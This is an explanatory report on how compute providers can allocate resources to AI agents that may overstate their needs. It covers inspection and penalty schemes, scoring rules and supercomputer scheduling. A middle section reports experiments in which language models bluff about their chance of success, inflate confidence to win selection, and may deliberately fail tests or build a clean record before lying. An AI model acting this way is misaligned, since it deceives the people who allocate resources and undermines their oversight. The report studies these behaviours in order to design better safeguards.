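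An honest high-need agent loses the grant and incurs the penalty in 5% of its requests, which lowers its average gain from 2 to 1.75. Changing the penalty doesn't alter this average if the provider inspects just often enough to deter lying. Deterrence requires that being caught lower a liar's payoff by 2 on average, and inspections flag true claims an eighth as often as false ones, so honest agents lose an eighth of 2, or 0.25. For example, a penalty of 4.25 would let the provider go back to inspecting 40% of requests, and honest agents would be flagged less often but lose more each time. *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* (2018) studies the general tradeoff between penalties and inspections, including how large fines must be when the inspection's error rate is fixed.

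A second, independent inspection helps more. If the provider penalises an agent only when both inspections flag its request, it catches 64% of the false claims it inspects and penalises 1% of the true ones. The honest agent's average loss drops from 0.25 to 0.03. The provider must begin by inspecting 62.5% of requests, but it still earns slightly more than before (1.58) because it refuses fewer genuine ones. The gain disappears if both inspections rely on the same misleading log and reach the same wrong result.

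### Using a forecast before inspecting

A forecast such as TokenCast's gives the provider some information before any inspection. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2019) study a principal who has a free but imperfect signal about an agent and can learn the truth through a costly inspection. Under the best rule, the agent gets what it wants without inspection if the signal is favourable enough to pass a cut-off. Otherwise it gets nothing unless it appeals, which always leads to an inspection. The principal does as well as it would if the agent could see the signal, so a provider following this rule would lose nothing by publishing its forecasts.

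In the running example without a penalty, the provider earns 1.5 by inspecting every request. Suppose a forecast predicts high need for 80% of high-need agents and only 5% of low-need ones. If the provider immediately grants the requests of agents predicted to have high need and inspects every appeal, it earns 1.60 and makes 6 inspections per 100 agents instead of 30. With a weaker forecast that predicts high need for 60% of high-need agents and 20% of low-need ones, the same rule earns only 1.12, so the provider should ignore the forecast and inspect every request. Forecasts made before a run starts may well be closer to the weaker case.

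### Who can pass for whom

*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) studies agents whose true type limits what they can claim. The revelation principle, which lets the provider consider only rules that make honesty worthwhile, can then fail.

Suppose an agent can doctor its memory log to show up to twice its real need. An agent that needs 16 gigabytes can then pass for one that needs 32, but not 64, while one that needs 32 can pass for one that needs 64. The provider wants to give a large machine to every agent that needs at least 32. If it accepts claims of 32, agents that need only 16 will claim 32 and get large machines too. If it accepts only claims of 64, the large machines go to exactly the agents that need at least 32, but those that need 32 have to lie and claim 64.

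Rules under which agents tell the truth are sufficient if an agent that can pass for a second type can also pass for any type the second can imitate. This condition fails in the example. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, argue that it may be too restrictive in economic settings, so they also consider rules under which agents don't tell the truth.

Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, avoid the difficulty by separating the claim from the test, which makes honest rules sufficient again. The agent reports its type, and the principal then chooses a pass-or-fail test. In the memory example, an agent can honestly declare 32 gigabytes, and the provider can still require a log showing 64, which the agent is able to produce.

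Their model also covers tests that each type passes with a certain probability. For example, 90% of high-need agents and 20% of low-need agents pass the faulty inspection above, while 60% and 30% pass a second test. If the provider uses the inspection and accepts a random two thirds of the agents that pass, it accepts 60% of high-need agents, the same as with the second test, but only 13% of low-need ones. The inspection is therefore better at picking out high-need agents, whatever the provider wants to do with the result. If every type has a best test in this sense, the provider can always use that one.

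An agent in this model can also fail any test on purpose, and the principal can't tell. Ball and Kattwinkel show that the principal can then reserve a good for agents able to pass a test, but not for agents unable to pass it. This is a serious problem for declared needs, because the evidence of need is often a failure. An agent that wants a stronger model can offer a weaker model's failure at the task as evidence, but if the agent controls the attempt, it can make the weaker model fail.

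The provider should therefore run such tests itself. In an earlier example, low-need agents finished 85% of the time with the ordinary allowance, and high-need agents finished 10% of the time. If the provider gives the task to its own copy of the agent with only the ordinary allowance, success is evidence against a claim of high need. This test catches 85% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, so it resembles the faulty inspection above. For the migration agent, it would use at most 200,000 tokens, a tenth of the two million requested. But the copy must not be able to tell that it is being tested, or it may fail deliberately too.

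### Making small mistakes inexpensive

A fixed penalty treats an agent that overstates its need by 5% like one that triples it. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) offer an alternative in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*. In their setting, students report their own scores on a home exam, and a teacher can retest them. Because some people misreport by mistake even when honesty is best, they require that a truthful student never gets less than she deserves, whatever the others do. If retests are noisy, any rule with penalties breaks this requirement, since an honest student may have a bad day. They therefore require only that truthful students get, on average, at least what they deserve.

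One of their rules can be adapted to requests of up to two million tokens. The provider inspects each request with a probability equal to the declared need divided by two million. The agent gets its declared need plus 0.5 million tokens if it isn't inspected, and twice the need that the inspection finds, minus 1.5 million, if it is. An agent that honestly declares a need of one million has a 50% chance of being inspected. It gets 1.5 million without an inspection and an average of 0.5 million with one, so on average it gets the one million it needs.

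If x is the declared share and t the true one, the agent's average grant, as a share of the maximum, is

(1 − x)(¼ + x) + x(2t − ¾) = ¼ + t² − (x − t)².

The agent does best by declaring x = t, and the last term gives its loss from a mistake. An error of 200,000 tokens lowers its average grant by only 20,000. The inspection can be noisy as long as it is right on average. An agent unsure of its need does best by declaring its average estimate, but if agents systematically underestimate their needs, even an honest average will be too low.

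However, if needs are spread evenly, the provider inspects half the requests and grants on average about 170,000 tokens more than agents need. Some agents also end up with a negative grant, which the provider would have to deduct from their later allowances. Meir and colleagues conjecture that without negative grants, no rule for noisy inspections can beat a mixture of inspecting everybody and giving everybody the maximum.

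The analogy is also weak because an agent can make its need look larger, whereas a student can't raise her grade by manipulating a retest, since she can do worse than her ability but not better. If the provider measured need by counting the tokens an agent used, the agent would earn two tokens for every extra one it wasted during an inspection.

### Use is not need

When usage is metered, idle resources suggest that an agent asked for too much, but full use doesn't show that it asked for the right amount. An agent can't finish with fewer tokens than it needs, but it can use more. *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (2014) gives a similar example from scheduling, in which a worker can pretend to be slower than it is but not faster.

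A charge for unused resources can punish the wrong agents. An agent that knowingly overstated its need can avoid the charge by wasting the surplus, as it can with a refundable deposit, but an honest agent that overestimated its need will stop when the work is done and pay the charge.

Agents also waste tokens for no strategic reason. When Bai and colleagues compared the four runs on each problem, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The most expensive runs had more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Models also used more tokens on the problems that all eight models failed than on those that all eight solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about two million for Kimi K2. It may arise because models can't reliably tell when to give up. High use may therefore mean that an agent was stuck, and a larger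 grant would only have let it continue for longer.

Comparing an agent with others helps only if they run on the same model. On the same problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5, so a limit based on GPT-5's use would make ordinary requests from the other two look exaggerated. But if all the copies of one model pad their use, comparing them with each other won't reveal it, and a forecast trained on their logs will include the padding in its estimate of normal use.

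## Do AI agents misstate things when it pays?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether language models exaggerate their resource needs to get more, but several have tested whether models misstate other things when doing so gives them an advantage.

### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who decides in each of two rounds whether to do a task herself or delegate it to an AI agent. In the version the researchers tested, a finished task is worth 1 to her. Doing it herself always works but takes effort worth 0.5. Delegating costs a fee of 0.1, and the agent succeeds 85% of the time on an easy task and 15% of the time on a hard one. Only the agent knows whether the task is easy or hard, and it reports one of the two percentages as its chance of success. Delegating is better for the user than doing the task herself only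 if she thinks that chance is above 60%.

The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or whether it is capable enough that most tasks are easy for it. An honest agent reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one acts only to maximize its fees. The user sees how well the agent performs only if she delegates to it, just as a provider learns nothing from a request it refuses.

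Honest reporting is not an equilibrium. Suppose the user expects every agent to be honest, and a strategic agent with a hard task claims an 85% chance of success. The user delegates the task and the agent collects its fee. If the agent then fails, the user blames bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. The false report therefore doesn't damage the agent's reputation, so every strategic agent would make it, and the user's expectation would be wrong.

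Once the user allows for false reports, a failure can make her stop trusting the agent, which then loses the next fee. If her trust would survive one failure, a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task by claiming high confidence. If her trust is fragile, a bluff earns the fee now but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. The agent then gains from bluffing every time only if the current round counts for more than 46% of its total payoff. A more patient agent bluffs on some hard tasks, just often enough that one failure leaves the user undecided about trusting it again. How often it bluffs depends on her beliefs, not on exactly how patient it is. Similarly, the share of false claims in the inspection game depends on the provider's costs, not on the agent's penalty.

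An agent may also under-report, claiming low confidence on an easy task. This helps the agent only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign of an easy task as a high one. Honest agents always report high confidence on easy tasks, so strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the reports only if the user believes they outnumber honest agents. In equilibria where this reversal occurs, a strategic agent reports low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on some hard ones, which makes the user less likely to delegate the hard ones and see the agent fail.

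A declaration of confidence is quite different from a declaration of need. The agent in this game is trying to win work, so it overstates what it can do. An agent seeking a larger grant would instead understate its chance of managing with the ordinary allowance. An agent seeking both might ask for little at first to win the task, then ask for more once it has started.

### What the language model did

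Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, in the strategic agent's role. They told it its true chance of success, so it couldn't misreport by mistake. They also told it how likely the user thought it was to be honest and able, and how much weight to give each round. Across 100 combinations of these settings and about 4,000 answers, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and under-reported on fewer than 2% of the easy ones.

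The table compares its bluffing rates with the theory in the cases where the user is willing to trust a high report.

| User's trust | Weight on current round | Predicted bluffing on hard tasks | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 5% to 45% | 57% on average | 56% |
| Fragile | 65% | 100% | 69% |
| Robust | 5% to 45% | 100% | 59% |
| Robust | 65% | 100% | 75% |

In the first row, the model's average bluffing rate matches the theory's largely by coincidence. The theory predicts rates from 14% to 93% depending on the user's beliefs, while the model's rates stayed between 52% and 62%. In the other rows, the model bluffed less than would have been to its advantage. It also bluffed more when the current round counted for more, even where its reputation was safe and the rounds' weights should have made no difference.

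The model's payoff forecasts explain much of this. Before choosing a report, it had to write down the expected payoff from each option. When these payoffs differed, it chose the option with the higher one 95% of the time. But its forecasts were too pessimistic. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at 68% on average. When her trust was robust, a second fee was guaranteed, but the model's forecasts included less than half of it. A model with better forecasts might therefore bluff more.

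A user who takes these reports at face value loses 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. If she knew how often the agent bluffs, she would recover less than a third of that loss. The rest is lost because the agent gives the same high report for easy and hard tasks. No real users took part, and the calculation assumes that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, which accounts for about two thirds of the loss.

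A second experiment comes closer to ordinary use because the model had to judge its own chances. It answered each of 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions twice, once with a plain request for its confidence and once inside the game. Its average confidence rose from 82% to 86% in the game, while its accuracy fell from 73% to 67%. The researchers couldn't establish why accuracy fell. The model's reports also became less informative in the game, as the gap between its average confidence when right and when wrong shrank from 29 percentage points to 14.

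### Paying for accurate reports

A provider could try to reward agents for accuracy. The usual tool is a proper scoring rule, which scores a stated probability by how close it was to what happened, so that an agent expects the highest score when it states its true belief. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* why this fails when the same reports are also used to allocate something scarce.

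In their main experiment, six agents each answered a web-search query and stated how confident they were that the answer was relevant. A coordinator used the answers of the two most confident agents. This is closer to a resource request, because the agents competed for two places. The agents ran on two small Qwen models and on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers fixed each agent's answer and first stated confidence, then asked for its confidence again under different payoffs.

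When selection was all that paid, the agents stated a confidence 22 percentage points higher on average than when nothing depended on it. Of those whose first report was too low for selection, 96% now claimed enough to pass the original cutoff. Adding a proper score cut the average inflation to 7 points, but 52% still crossed the cutoff. (Some of the movement is noise. Even with nothing at stake, second reports differed from first ones by 18.5 points on average.)

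The score is too weak to deter exaggeration by an agent just below the cutoff for selection. Suppose selection is worth 1, and an agent believes its answer has a 50% chance of being relevant but must report 56% to be selected. Reporting 56% lowers its expected score by the square of the exaggeration, 0.06² = 0.0036. The score would have to count for about 280 times as much to outweigh the gain from selection, and even that wouldn't deter an agent closer to the cutoff.

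The remedy is to deduct the value of being selected from what a selected agent earns, so that only the score influences its report. Zhou and colleagues' own mechanism also charges each agent for the value that others lose when it takes a place, as in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, and credits it for useful answers. They gave the models a tool that listed the expected payoff of every possible report. With the proper score alone, 75% of the agents below the cutoff crossed it. With the deduction, 2% did, and with the full mechanism, under 1%. Because the tool supplied the payoffs, these results show that models can usually pick a good option from a table, but not that they would work out for themselves that honest reporting is their best option.

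To calculate a score, the provider has to find out whether the answer was relevant. It can do this for a random share of reports and scale up the payments to match. If it audits 10% of reports, each audited agent gets ten times the normal score, and the average payment stays the same. An agent that cares only about its average payment has no more reason to lie than before. But at an audit rate of 10%, the variance of the payments was 15 times as high as with full auditing in the search task and 30 times in a database task, and the provider audited no one in more than half the rounds.

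Zhou and colleagues kept the reports fixed while they varied the audit rate, so these figures describe the risk in the payments, not how models respond to it. A model that gave more weight to the many unaudited rounds than to the rare large payment might well exaggerate more.

A compute provider would also have trouble working out the deduction, because it would have to know what a grant is worth to the agent. If the grant is worth 0.05 more than the provider deducts, an agent rewarded only by the score can gain from exaggerating by up to √0.05, or about 22 percentage points, to get past a cutoff. In simulations where a program picked the best report for each agent, a 5% error in the deduction reduced the share of queries with the right selection from 100% to about 15%. With the full mechanism, the share was 46.5%.

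### Claims that can be spot-checked

In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) study an agent that must justify a request. One copy of GPT-4.1 plays a trader who proposes a deal, and another plays a risk manager who approves or rejects it. The trader knows whether the deal stays within the firm's risk limits, and can attach a short explanation and four claims in a fixed format, covering its purpose, its compliance with two limits and its confidence. The manager audits a share of proposals and checks between one and four of the claims. The setup resembles a permission request, where the provider wants to know whether the agent's purpose and risk are acceptable.

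About half the deals were close to a limit but within it. With the claims attached, the manager approved at least 96% of these borderline deals, whatever the audit rate. Without the claims, it approved about 9% when it never audited and none when it always did. The gap is largely due to the manager's rules, under which it rejects borderline proposals without checkable claims. Since every borderline deal was acceptable, the approval rate doesn't show whether the manager could tell good deals from bad ones.

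The number of claims checked made little difference. The table shows the results when the manager audited 30% of proposals.

| Claims checked per audit | Borderline deals approved | Approved deals that broke a limit | Audits that found a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 98% | 1.2% | 22% |
| 4 | 98% | 1.0% | 26% |

Bańka and Chudziak's own formula casts doubt on their conclusion that the threat of a single random check is enough to keep the trader honest. In their model, the trader gains V if the manager approves a bad deal and loses L if an audit exposes it. Ignoring the cost of writing, the trader gains by lying on average unless the chance of detection is at least V/(V + L), the same formula that gives 40% in the running example. This threshold is 33% in the basic case, where V is 1 and L is 2, and 67% in a high-temptation case, where V is 2 and L is 1. Audits covered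 30% of proposals, which is below both thresholds, so a trader that cared only about its payoff would have lied in both cases. Yet even under high temptation, only 0.4% of the approved deals broke a limit.

Something other than the audits must have kept most bad deals out. GPT-4.1 may have been reluctant to make false claims, or may not have worked out that it would gain from them. Bańka and Chudziak say that deception rises under high temptation if the manager never audits, but they give no figures for that case, so readers can't compare the two cases to see what the audits contributed.

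### When the provider is an AI

An orchestrating agent that hands out compute to other agents has to decide when to check them. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures how much language models will pay to check a partner's work. In its game, a team of four escapes a room if one of them enters the correct four-part password. Each agent can solve one part. For the other parts, it can see who has endorsed an answer, but it has to pay one of its four coins to open a puzzle and solve it itself. A wrong password kills the agent that enters it. If no agent enters a password, the game eliminates one at random. Survivors of a successful escape keep their remaining coins.

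Three of the agents were copies of the same model. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could decide when it would be wrong. Chen compared how often each model checked with and without memory of earlier games.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | With a partner that was always right | After the partner failed in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
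| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four larger models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85% when their partner proved reliable, while the two smaller ones cut it much less. The samples were small, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures.

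The models reacted differently to failures. After one early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the scripted partner's puzzle, up from 7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also focused on that puzzle. The two Claude models kept spreading their checks over the whole team, and Sonnet's total number of checks stayed the same as with a partner that had never failed. But both Claude models checked more when the partner failed twice after three reliable games.

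Trust usually recovered only partly over the next several games, and more slowly if the failures came close together. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the partner's puzzle when that partner had failed in the first two games, but only 24% when it had failed in the first and fifth. A provider that behaved like this would closely watch an agent that made several false claims in one afternoon, but might forgive the same number spread over a month.

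Checking more didn't make the teams safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and earned the least in every scenario, and 99% of its deaths happened because nobody had entered a password. GPT-5.1 earned the most in every scenario. But the game penalizes delay heavily, while a provider may lose almost nothing by taking another minute to inspect a request.

The scripted partner also had no motive to deceive. Chen's larger models checked a partner less as its record improved, but under the theory of repeated requests, a provider should check an agent less when the agent has more to lose. These rules conflict at the end of a long relationship, when the provider should inspect every request under the theory but would check least if it relied on the agent's record. A strategic agent could exploit a provider that relied on its record by staying honest until a false claim was worth enough.

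### Does role-play show what deployed agents do?

The prompt in Arghal and colleagues' main experiment tells the model that it is strategic, that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, and that it should maximize its payoff. A model that bluffs under these instructions may just be following them. If so, the 56% figure shows that the model can bluff when asked but provides little evidence of how agents tend to behave at work.

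Zhou and colleagues' experiment partly answers this objection. They compared the same models under different payoffs, with a control in which nothing was at stake, and found that the payoffs themselves raised the models' reports. But a model trained to follow instructions may treat a stated payoff as an instruction.

A developer who tells a deployed agent to finish every task whatever it takes gives it a reason to exaggerate its resource needs, perhaps without intending to. A cloud operator usually can't see the prompts of the agents it serves, so how a model behaves under a prompt that encourages self-interest matters to the operator even if the model is honest by default.

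The exact rates are less useful because they depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Across five prompts for the same game, the model bluffed on 56% to 86% of hard tasks. The rate was highest with a prompt that didn't say how the user made decisions, and lowest with the one that made the model write down its expected payoffs. If low-need agents in the running example made false claims at these rates, a provider that granted every request without inspection would earn 0.2 per agent at 56% and lose 0.6 at 86%. Inspecting every request would earn it 1.1 per agent at 56% and 0.9 at 86%.

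Honesty also varies between models under the same rules. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes a mechanism designed to make truthful bidding the best strategy. One small Llama model's winning bid was truthful in only 1 of 30 trials, though it was usually close, while another's was truthful in all 30. The second model at first appeared less truthful because the software mistook the first number in its reasoning for its bid.

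Records of real work are better evidence than these games of what agents tend to do. The rate of severe misrepresentation in Transluce's coding sessions was 2%, far below the rates in the games. But nobody varied what the agents stood to gain in those sessions, so the 2% rate doesn't show how they would respond if a false statement brought them more compute.

### The missing experiment

Some studies involve language models and scarce resources but don't test declared needs. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026), models bid repeatedly for shares of one divisible resource. Each agent pays its bid and gets a share proportional to it, so a bid is not a claim about need and can't be true or false.

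*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) reports 240 runs comparing a fixed small model with a rule for allocating model capacity. The rule raised the success rate from 90% to nearly 100%, at about five times the cost. A persuasive prompt made no difference. The tests couldn't show whether agents would manipulate their own reports, but they do show that a provider can overspend without any agent lying to it.

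The closest evidence is a single case in *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026), where an agent with a fixed allowance of just under 12 GPU-hours reserved too much GPU capacity. The paper treats this as a poor estimate of running time, not a lie.

Researchers could adapt the mathematics experiment to test directly whether agents exaggerate for gain. They would ask an agent how many tokens a task needs, once when nothing depends on the answer and once when the answer sets its budget, without telling it to be strategic. An agent that merely estimates badly should give similar answers both times, while one that exaggerates for gain should ask for more in the second case. Because token use varies so much between runs, they would have to run each task several times to learn how many tokens it really needs. They could then add inspections at different rates to see whether the exaggeration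 shrinks.

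## How do computing systems treat declared needs in practice?

Supercomputer centres have dealt with exaggerated requests from human users for decades, and their logs record what each user declared and what the job used. A user typically declares how many processors a job needs and how long it will run. The scheduler accepts these figures without checking them, but kills the job if it reaches the declared time limit.

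### Why people ask for too much time

Schedulers use the declared time for backfilling. Suppose the first job in the queue needs the whole machine, and half the processors will be busy for another two hours. The scheduler lets a smaller job run first on the idle half if its owner declared less than two hours. A short declaration can therefore get a job started sooner, but the scheduler will kill the job if it runs past its declared time. Designers expected these two pressures to keep declarations accurate.

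Mu'alem and Feitelson (2001), in *Utilization, Predictability, Workloads, and User Runtime Estimates in Scheduling the IBM SP2*, compared declared and actual runtimes in the logs of about 175,000 jobs on three machines. Jobs that ran for at least 90 seconds and ended normally used anywhere from 0 to 100% of their declared time, spread fairly evenly across that range. A job declared at one hour was about as likely to take ten minutes as fifty. The scheduler had killed about 95% or more of the jobs that used exactly their declared time. Mu'alem and Feitelson conclude that users cared much more about keeping their jobs alive than about helping the scheduler plan.

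Users' fear of having their jobs killed only partly explains why their estimates are inaccurate. Lee, Schwartzman and colleagues (2004) removed that threat and offered users a reward for accuracy. About half of the users then gave a better estimate, but average accuracy didn't improve much. Many users probably didn't know how long their jobs would take, so no penalty or reward could have made their estimates accurate.

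Over-requesting is still common. *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (Cochard and Simon, 2026) describes 44.7 million jobs from 945 users of a French physics computing centre. The median completed job used about 10% of the time its owner had requested. On the main group of machines, the scheduler had allocated 95% of the memory, but jobs used only 50%. Users had little reason to request less time, since half the jobs started within 17 seconds of becoming eligible and could hardly have started sooner.

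Large requests were more accurate than small ones. When Cochard and Simon weight each job by its running time, the median share of requested time used rises above 20%. Demanding jobs also used a larger share of the memory they requested. *TARE* (2026), a study of runtime prediction, likewise finds that users' estimates are especially useful for the jobs that use the most resources. The cheap-talk model predicts the opposite, because its label for the largest needs covers the widest range. Cochard and Simon suggest the reason is that users study their long jobs more carefully. An AI agent may take no more care over a large request than a small one unless its developer gives it a reason to.

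Padded time limits can even improve scheduling. When Mu'alem and Feitelson doubled every user's estimate in simulations of the three machines, average response times fell by 0.9% to 10.9%. Looser estimates seem to make it easier to fit short jobs into gaps. Padded memory requests have no such benefit, because other jobs can't use memory that one job has reserved, even if it sits idle.

### When asking for more is free

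Most of these systems kill a job that requests too little but penalize excessive requests lightly or not at all. An honest agent unsure of its need will therefore request more than it usually uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent expects to need 16 gigabytes of memory with probability 90% and 64 gigabytes otherwise, and that it loses 10 points if it crashes. Requesting 64 gigabytes instead of 16 avoids an average loss of 1 point, so the agent requests 64 unless it would lose more than that by requesting the extra memory. In nine runs out of ten, it then uses only a quarter of what it requested.

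The request may still be justified. If a crash would also do serious harm to the provider, the provider would grant 64 gigabytes even if it knew as much as the agent did. Low utilisation can therefore reflect a safety margin against crashes rather than a false claim.

A provider needs less capacity to cover many agents from a shared reserve than to give each agent its own. Ten such agents request 640 gigabytes in total. If their needs are independent, 320 gigabytes will be enough unless four or more of them need 64 gigabytes at the same time, which happens 1.3% of the time. The provider doesn't have to find out which agents exaggerated. But if all ten are copies of one model running the same test suite at the same hour, their needs may peak together, in which case the 1.3% figure no longer holds.

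The French centre does this by listing its machines as having about 30% more memory than they do. If the jobs on a machine together try to use too much, the system kills some of them and reschedules them later, including jobs that stayed within their requests. This overbooking works partly because users request more memory than they need. If they all requested exactly what they needed, the same 30% would get many more jobs killed.

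Google goes further and often sets the limit itself. Its operators had also asked for more than their jobs needed, because the system might slow down or kill a job that exceeded its limit. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of the same name that sets limits automatically from records of past use. Jobs under Autopilot left 23% of their limit unused, compared with 46% for jobs managed by hand. By 2020, jobs under Autopilot accounted for over 48% of resource use across Google's machines. A later paper, summarised on Google Research's *Krzysztof Rzadca* profile page, describes a method that predicts the peak use of a whole machine instead of adding up the limits of its tasks. This raised usable processor capacity by 10% to 16%.

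Autopilot meters usage instead of trusting declarations. This can work well for a service whose behavior stays steady, but predicting from past runs is risky when the system kills a job for exceeding a limit that was set too low. Mu'alem and Feitelson tried setting each job's time limit from the user's earlier runs of the same program, with a safety margin of one and a half standard deviations. With these limits, the scheduler would have killed 19% of the jobs that had finished.

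### Dominant resource fairness

Users also game rules that don't rely on their estimates. Ali Ghodsi and colleagues give two examples in their 2011 paper "Dominant Resource Fairness". A Yahoo cluster had separate slots for two phases of data processing, called map and reduce. One user noticed that map slots were scarce, so he did his map work inside long reduce phases. A search company treated high utilisation as evidence of need and offered dedicated machines to users who could guarantee it. Users responded by adding infinite loops to their code to raise their utilisation.

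Ghodsi and colleagues propose a rule for sharing several resources at once. A user's dominant resource is the one that each of its tasks uses the largest fraction of. The scheduler gives every user the same fraction of its dominant resource, as far as the machines allow.

In the paper's example, two users, A and B, share 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, so B's dominant resource is processors. The scheduler runs three tasks for A and two for B, which gives A 12 of the 18 gigabytes and B 6 of the 9 processors, so each user has two thirds of their dominant resource.

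Now suppose B misstates what its tasks need. The table extends the example, allowing fractions of a task.

| What B does | Tasks A can run | Tasks B can run |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 3 | 2 |
| Declares 3 gigabytes per task instead of 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Declares 6 gigabytes per task | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Declares 4 processors per task instead of 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Declares half a gigabyte per task | 3 | 1 |
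| Registers as two users | 1.8 | 2.4 |

The proof that honesty is best assumes, as Dehghan and colleagues do, that extra resources are useless. Under that assumption, B never gains by overstating or understating how much of each resource one task needs. But exaggeration doesn't always hurt B either. Some memory is left over when both users are honest, so B can triple its declared memory need without losing anything. If the spare memory makes its tasks run even slightly faster, B gains from the lie.

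The rule also doesn't test whether B has useful work for its share. If B has only one task, A could run 4.25 tasks instead of 3. But B can claim to have plenty of work, and loses nothing by occupying its full share. Dominant resource fairness is therefore a kind of quota. It gives each user a share and removes one reason to misstate how the user will use it, but it doesn't move resources to the user that needs them most. In the running example, every agent gains 2 from the large grant, so low-need agents would still take as much as the rule allowed. The last row shows that the quota must also apply to owners rather than accounts, as with the quotas on repeated requests.

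### Labelling each tool call

Programs written for AI agents have started to prompt the agents to declare their own resource needs. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, began by measuring how coding agents use memory. They ran Claude Code on 111 software tasks with one model and on 33 of the same tasks with another. Peak memory ranged from 197 megabytes to 4 gigabytes. The agent program used about 185 megabytes, and nearly all the rest came from tools it called, especially test suites.

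These peaks are brief. In the most extreme case, an agent working on a medical imaging library reached 4,060 megabytes, 15.4 times its average of 264. The bursts lasted a second or two. A fixed limit at the peak would waste over 90% of the memory, while one at the average would kill the agent during a burst. The agent would then lose its context and might take an entirely different approach when it restarted. It is also difficult to predict needs from past runs, since three runs of one task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions.

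AgentCgroup, which Zheng and colleagues built, lets an agent label a tool call just before making it. The agent might write "memory:high" before running a test suite and "memory:low" before reading a file. A small program turns the label into a soft limit for that call. If the call exceeds the limit, the operating system slows it down before taking harsher measures. If the system has to kill the call or can't slow it enough, the agent receives a message that can give the call's peak memory use and suggest a smaller step.

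Asking at this point makes sense because the agent has more information than it did at the start of the task, including whether it is about to run tests or a version-control command. Tests raised memory use by up to about 518 megabytes in 95% of cases with one of the models, while version-control commands raised it by an average of 13.5 megabytes. The provider can also see the command, but that isn't always enough to predict memory use. One project's commands reached an average peak of 4 gigabytes, while another's needed only 291 megabytes.

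The labels are cheap talk. An agent that wrongly says "low" gets a slow tool call and a message, but AgentCgroup describes no consequence for an agent that wrongly says "high". The labels are therefore uninformative if every agent prefers a looser limit. AgentCgroup already records the peak memory of every call, so a provider could discourage false labels by comparing them with those peaks and ignoring labels from agents that keep saying "high" before calls that use 20 megabytes.

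Zheng and colleagues replayed three recordings of memory use at 50 times normal speed and decided in advance which one had high priority. With 1,100 megabytes available and a combined demand of about 1,233, ordinary Linux killed one of the three processes, while AgentCgroup slowed the low-priority ones and let all three finish. With 1,300 megabytes, AgentCgroup cut the high-priority process's 95th-percentile memory allocation delay from 71 to 50 milliseconds. These published results show that slowing processes down can replace killing them. They don't test whether agents label their calls accurately or try smaller steps when told to, because a recording can't declare a need or respond to a message.

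### Budgets that stop an agent

Another approach is to give the agent a budget and stop it when the budget runs out. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) motivates this with the story of two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The paper's contract specifies, among other things, what an agent should deliver, which tools it may use, and how many tokens, calls and minutes it may spend. A separate program adds up the agent's consumption after each action and halts the agent at the limit, whether or not it cooperates.

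The program receives a model call's token count only after the call ends, so it can't prevent a single large call from exceeding the budget. In one run, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the program halted it.

In the largest of four experiments, two agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. Under contracts, they used 90% fewer tokens on average, 3,461 instead of 34,606. They solved 52.9% of the problems instead of 60.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The token limit probably explains little of the reduction in token use, because the limit was 50,000, more than fourteen times the average use. The agents under contract also saw their remaining budget and could revise their code for at most three rounds instead of six. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it doesn't show how much each one reduced token use.

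Ye and Tan describe three ways to divide a total budget among agents: equally, in proportion to the estimated complexity of their tasks, or by negotiation. In a negotiation, agents request budgets and a coordinator decides, with caps to stop agents from claiming too much. None of the four experiments tests negotiation, the only one of the three methods that relies on agents' declarations.

Dividing resources in proportion to declared needs could easily leave honest agents short. Suppose three agents each need 30,000 tokens, and the coordinator has 90,000 to divide. If one agent asks for 60,000, it gets 45,000 and the others get 22,500 each. Unused tokens return to a common pool when an agent finishes, but this gives the agent no reason to ask for less and comes too late for agents that have already run out. A cap would limit these shortfalls but not prevent them.

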